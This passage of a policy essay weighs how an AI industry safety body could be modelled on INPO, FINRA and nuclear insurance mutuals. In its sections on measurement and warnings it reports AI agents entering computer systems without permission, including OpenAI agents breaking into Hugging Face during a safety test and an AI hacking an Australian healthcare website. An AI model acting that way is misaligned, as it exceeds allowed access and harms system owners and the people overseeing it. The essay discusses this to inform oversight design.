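| Legal power | None of its own, but the NRC accepts its training accreditation | Its rules bind members with the force of law | None announced |
| Membership | Voluntary, though NEIL requires it | Compulsory for brokerage firms | Undecided |
| Sanctions | Private ratings, pressure through boards, suspension | Fines, restitution, suspension, permanent bars | Not yet set out |
| Secrecy | Evaluations and ratings stay private | Major rule changes go out for public comment, but critics want more openness | Undecided |
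| Public supervision | No agency approves its standards | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals | None planned |

The Standards Authority's planners say they are modeling it on FINRA, but they have not yet given it compulsory membership, legal force or a public supervisor. Without these, it would be more like INPO in 1980, although INPO had the NRC's backing from the start and the utilities were already setting up NEIL.

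FINRA's powers are attractive because they would work even on a company that did not want to cooperate. A brokerage that FINRA expels can hardly stay in business, whereas a utility that INPO suspends can legally keep running its reactors. FINRA also shows that self-regulation can work on a large scale. It has more than 3,000 member firms and a $1.3 billion budget, about 12 times INPO's.

A Cato Institute article from September 2026 uses the history of financial regulation to explain how giving an industry body legal power can lead to more government control over it. In the 1930s Congress let stock exchanges largely govern themselves. The SEC's chairman at the time said that government would keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", which is close to how Rees describes the NRC's role behind INPO. But private regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control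 over the exchanges' rules and decisions.

The Constitution also generally bars Congress from letting a private body force companies to do things unless public officials keep the final say. A federal appeals court recently concluded that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body with the power to block a model would therefore need government review, which could reduce the speed that makes self-regulation appealing. INPO largely avoids this problem because it cannot stop anyone from operating.

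The Cato article proposes splitting the work among several specialised private bodies, each under an existing agency. One might test models for cyber risks and another for biological ones. This would bring in more expertise, but INPO's experience suggests that a body looking at only one kind of risk could easily miss a cause common to several problems. At Peach Bottom, the company's management was the common cause of the plant's many faults.

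An AI body could be more open than INPO whichever design it followed. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three levels of disclosure: unclassified ratings, detailed findings that only the company sees, and classified information about dangerous capabilities. If the ratings were public, customers and legislators could see which company was doing badly, which Pennsylvania's officials could not do in 1986.

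### Shared fate among competitors

There is already some evidence that what happens to one AI company affects the others. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government later lifted both restrictions. Similarly, in 1979 the NRC shut down every Babcock & Wilcox reactor because of an accident at one. Public opinion could also turn against the whole industry. Thomas cites a finding that 80 per cent of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if it slows progress.

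But a company might also gain from a rival's accident. Many AI customers could switch to a competitor, which utility customers in 1979 could not easily do. Trout notes that people can already compare the everyday reliability of consumer AI products fairly well, so a modest failure might hurt only the company responsible. After a much larger failure, a government might decide that AI was too important to the economy or the military to restrict. If companies expect the government to rescue them, they have less reason to fear each other's mistakes.

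Shared fate can also encourage secrecy, because an industry can protect its reputation by keeping quiet about accidents as well as by preventing them. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging information about both began to come out. Trout reports that the two sides abruptly settled under pressure from other plant owners, who wanted to avoid more bad publicity.

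Even companies that would all suffer from an accident may still take too many risks. Suppose a serious accident would cost six equal companies $100 billion in total. One of them can earn an extra $300 million by skipping a month of testing, which raises the chance of the accident by one percentage point. The expected cost to the industry is $1 billion, but the company bears only a sixth of it:

$100 billion × 1% ÷ 6 ≈ $167 million

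An AI company gains by skipping the tests, although the industry as a whole loses. Utilities also had some reason to cut corners, as the hurried outages at Davis-Besse showed, but they could not win a neighbour's customers that way.

AI companies have already faced this choice. According to Thomas, Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". OpenAI cut the time it spent testing models before release. This pressure from rivals is the biggest difference from INPO's founding.

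Competing firms can regulate themselves. Brokerage firms compete fiercely and still follow FINRA's rules, because the law requires every firm to belong and so no firm loses customers by complying. Thomas adds that competitors may even help with enforcement, because each has a reason to want the others inspected. In a voluntary AI body, however, if five companies agreed to test for an extra month and the sixth refused, the five would lose customers to the sixth.

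Such an agreement could also break antitrust law. A regulator or a smaller competitor might see the companies' safety rule as rivals agreeing to hold back their products. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere has already accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. INPO's founders faced antitrust concerns when they tried to tie insurance to membership. Thomas wants Congress to create an exemption for safety work. He suggests that until then, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which can protect companies from antitrust claims.

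The small number of companies should help. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, compared with 22 at INPO, so a poor performer could not go unnoticed. Most of the companies also have some practice working together through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that coordinates safety work. In April its members included every major American developer except Elon Musk's xAI. Trout thinks the forum has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO.

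But a group this small could easily favor its largest members. They might define a "frontier" model to suit themselves, or write rules that new competitors could not afford to follow. A board of chief executives like INPO's would be a poor choice for companies that compete so directly. Thomas would give independent directors a majority and let member companies elect the rest, so that no company had a guaranteed seat.

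### Measuring safety without giving away secrets

INPO's data let a plant such as Oconee compare its three reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry, according to Gallier's interview with Place. AI developers have no comparable data. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no settled science of testing advanced models. Models soon reach the top scores on standard tests, evaluators often do not report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate for one version may mean little once the company changes the model.

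INPO took years to develop its measures too. An AI body could start by measuring something easy to define, such as how often AI agents, which carry out tasks largely on their own, enter computer systems without permission.

Even a simple count like this could be misleading. Suppose one company's agents do this 100 times in a year and the company notices 90 per cent of the cases. Another company's agents do it 300 times, but it notices only 20 per cent:

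100 × 90% = 90 reported cases

300 × 20% = 60 reported cases

The second company looks safer, although its agents broke the rules three times as often. INPO rarely has this problem with scrams, because nobody can overlook a reactor shutting down. An AI body would have to check how well each company monitors its agents, perhaps by staging break-ins without warning and counting how many the company catches. INPO does something similar when it puts control room crews through simulated accidents.

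AI companies would find it harder to copy INPO's use of visiting peers. A maintenance manager can watch a crew at another utility without learning much that would help his own company take that utility's customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic might see training methods worth a great deal to OpenAI, and could remember them without copying any files. A nondisclosure agreement would help, but it would be hard to prove later where an idea had come from.

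The visitors could look only at safety procedures, but Thomas points out that a proper assessment of risk needs details of training data and methods. Without these details, the visitors would have to rely on the company's own account, as outside reviewers seem to have done at Davis-Besse. At present each company decides how much outside evaluators may see, usually for one release at a time. Nguyen and colleagues want companies to promise access to their models, including those used only internally, and several years of funding, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

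A permanent staff would reduce the risk to trade secrets. Thomas would have full-time employees test models and audit companies, while member companies lent people mainly to help write the rules. He estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each. A staff as large as INPO's would then cost:

300 × $1 million = $300 million a year

Split among six companies, that is $50 million each, which is little compared with the billions of dollars of computing a leading model can require. The companies could afford this, but they would lose one of INPO's main benefits, the good ideas that visiting peers take home.

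Some findings about AI models would be too dangerous to share as widely as INPO shares its reports. INPO can tell every utility about a faulty valve because the information helps them and is of little use to most other people. A report on how an AI model broke a widely used form of encryption could help an attacker. The White House said in December that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency still urged organisations to upgrade their encryption standards. An AI body with access to every company's unreleased models would also be an obvious target for foreign spies.

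### Insurance and government power

NEIL gives utilities a financial reason to take INPO seriously, but AI developers have no equivalent insurer. According to Trout, the AI insurance policies now on sale cover only small and medium-sized accidents. aashishreddy, who writes about how nuclear insurance might apply to AI, sees a major obstacle in how hard the risk is to price. Thomas writes that insurers failed for decades to reduce cyber risks, partly because companies kept their data private and the data soon went out of date.

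Nuclear insurers also had little data at first, so a lack of data need not rule out AI insurance. Trout thinks the kind of insurer matters more. American Nuclear Insurers, which is not a mutual, already covered nuclear plants before Three Mile Island but did not prevent the accident. Trout takes this as a sign that a mutual such as NEIL handles industry-wide risks better. One accident is weak evidence for that, but companies plausibly watch each other more closely when they have to pay each other's claims.

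A mutual with only six members would have trouble paying for a catastrophe. If one cost $60 billion, each company would owe $10 billion, perhaps just as customers and investors were abandoning them. NEIL also mainly covers its members' own losses, such as damage to a plant. An AI accident might harm millions of other people and leave the developer's data centres untouched, so the company would have less reason to buy insurance voluntarily.

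Trout accepts that such an insurer is unlikely to appear unless the law requires developers to buy insurance. This is consistent with NEIL's history, since much of its influence comes from an NRC rule that makes utilities carry property insurance. Trout would also stop a company from meeting the requirement by setting up an insurer that covers only itself, because then no other company would have a reason to check its work.

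The government can already stop an AI model, as the Fable 5 case showed. But officials improvised the restrictions and lifted them after informal talks, so it is hard for a company to know what would bring them back. That uncertainty may frighten companies for a while, but it gives them little guidance on what to fix. Even at Peach Bottom, where the NRC had clear power to close the plant, the company did not change until the agency used that power.

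Congress is considering an AI regulator that would be closer to the NRC than to INPO. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The strongest, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Another, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None has become law, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the government could issue emergency orders much sooner.

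The administration has shown little enthusiasm for new rules. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the companies signed the accord, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that if companies define safety on their own terms, "there are no standards".

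The threat of a law may still encourage companies to act, as fear of the NRC did in 1979. But the utilities already had a regulator that could close their plants, whereas the White House has told the leading AI companies to start with self-regulation and see whether government powers follow. If their industry body can't persuade a member to change, there may be nobody else with clear authority to step in.

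### Developers who stay outside

An American AI body could not cover every company that might cause harm. The planners of the Standards Authority do not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Foreign companies may also refuse to take part. The utilities had this problem with Soviet reactors, but a reactor stays in one country. People can copy a model across borders in hours, and its developer cannot take it back.

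Trout describes a related danger called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several well-meaning companies each have to judge whether a certain kind of model is safe to release. If it is in fact dangerous, it takes only one mistaken company to cause harm. With n companies that each have an independent chance p of wrongly deciding to release it, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

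If p is 5 per cent, the chance is about 14 per cent with three companies and 46 per cent with 12. Sharing information should make members less likely to misjudge a model, but it does not help with a company that does not join and ignores the information.

Thomas would deal with outsiders through the businesses that offer their models to customers. American cloud companies could host a foreign model only if it had passed the required tests. The government could keep a register of open-weight models that had passed, and businesses using them would have to declare that they had not weakened the safeguards. A determined person could still download an unapproved model, but the rules would cover most business use, which Thomas says accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk.

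These measures need legislation, but a voluntary body could start without them. INPO improved American plants even though it had no authority over Chernobyl, and a body that made three or six leading companies more careful could still prevent accidents. The case for starting this way is strongest while those companies make the most dangerous models, and it weakens as developers outside the body catch up.

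### The pace of change

INPO can visit a nuclear plant every two years and still find much the same equipment, but AI developers can change their systems far more in that time. The UK government's AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. Some dangers now appear while a company is still developing a model, so a test just before release may come too late.

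FINRA's minor rule changes take effect as soon as it publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. An AI body could replace an outdated test in the same way, without waiting for Congress. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest certifying a company's processes and monitoring them continuously, much as INPO now monitors plants between visits.

INPO's emphasis on management may suit AI better than its visiting schedule does, because a company's habits may outlast several of its models. Evaluators could ask who is allowed to delay a release, whether that person has ever done so, and what happened to the last employee who reported a problem. The answers would still be useful after the next model came out. But if companies hand more of their research to AI systems, evaluators will have fewer people to observe. INPO has the same difficulty with reactors that need hardly any operators.

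### Waiting for a warning

Three Mile Island was an effective warning. It frightened the country but released very little radioactivity, and the Kemeny Commission explained it within seven months. Its lessons applied to reactors that would run for decades. A serious AI accident might have none of these features.

The 1977 event at Davis-Besse showed that an accident may change nothing if it doesn't frighten anyone. Some recent AI incidents may be warnings of this kind. During a safety test, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Bhardwaj reports that an AI system hacked a government healthcare website in Australia. These incidents worried many people in the industry, but in September President Trump was still dismissing warnings about AI as "hoaxes".

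INPO came out of an accident serious enough to scare the utilities but mild enough to leave them in business. If a frightening AI accident is not contained, the lesson may come too late. Thomas argues that someone has to check models before release, because some of the harms AI companies warn about would be irreversible and no court could compensate the victims. Even a disaster from which society recovered might lead the public to stop accepting self-regulation.

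It may also be hard to agree on what caused an AI accident. Investigators traced the Three Mile Island accident to a stuck valve and a mistake that a crew at another plant had also made. If an AI agent damaged a hospital's computer system, the developer might blame the hospital's instructions, while the hospital blamed the model. Other developers could say that they trained their models differently. Without a clear diagnosis, each company could conclude that it had nothing to fix.

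Lessons go out of date sooner when the technology changes quickly. INPO could take until the mid-1980s to settle its grades and indicators because the plants were still in use. If an AI body took five years to learn from an accident, the models involved would probably be long out of use by then, although lessons about how companies train and supervise their staff might still apply.

A simple calculation shows what waiting could cost. Suppose warnings that people take seriously happen on average once every ten years and disasters once every 50 years, independently of each other. Suppose too that a safety body needs five years to become effective. If the industry waits for a warning before it starts, the chance that the warning comes first and no disaster follows in the next five years is:

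0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.02) × e^(−0.02 × 5) ≈ 75%

That leaves a 25 per cent chance of a disaster before the body is ready. If the industry starts now, the chance of a disaster during the five years is about 10 per cent. The rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But waiting is worse under any such assumptions, and worse still if the risk is growing. The main argument for waiting is political, since companies may not accept strict rules until something has scared them.

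Trout answers that AI companies do not have to repeat the nuclear industry's history. They know what Three Mile Island did to the utilities, and they can act on the incidents they have already seen. There is some evidence that they will do so. The Hugging Face break-in added to the pressure for common standards, and six companies have agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing the accord.

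However, accepting an auditor's unwelcome findings is harder than hiring the auditor, and nobody has yet seen how these companies will respond to such findings. 李 quotes a person who worked with the Frontier Model Forum and doubts that another organisation would solve the problem, because companies and politicians sometimes create organisations mainly to answer public concern.

INPO investigated the 1980 accident at Crystal River before it had finished its criteria or hired most of its staff. AI companies could do the same with the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI could let outside investigators and engineers from its rivals establish what its agents did and why nobody stopped them, and share the results with every other developer. This would not require an agreed measure of safety, a new insurer or an act of Congress.
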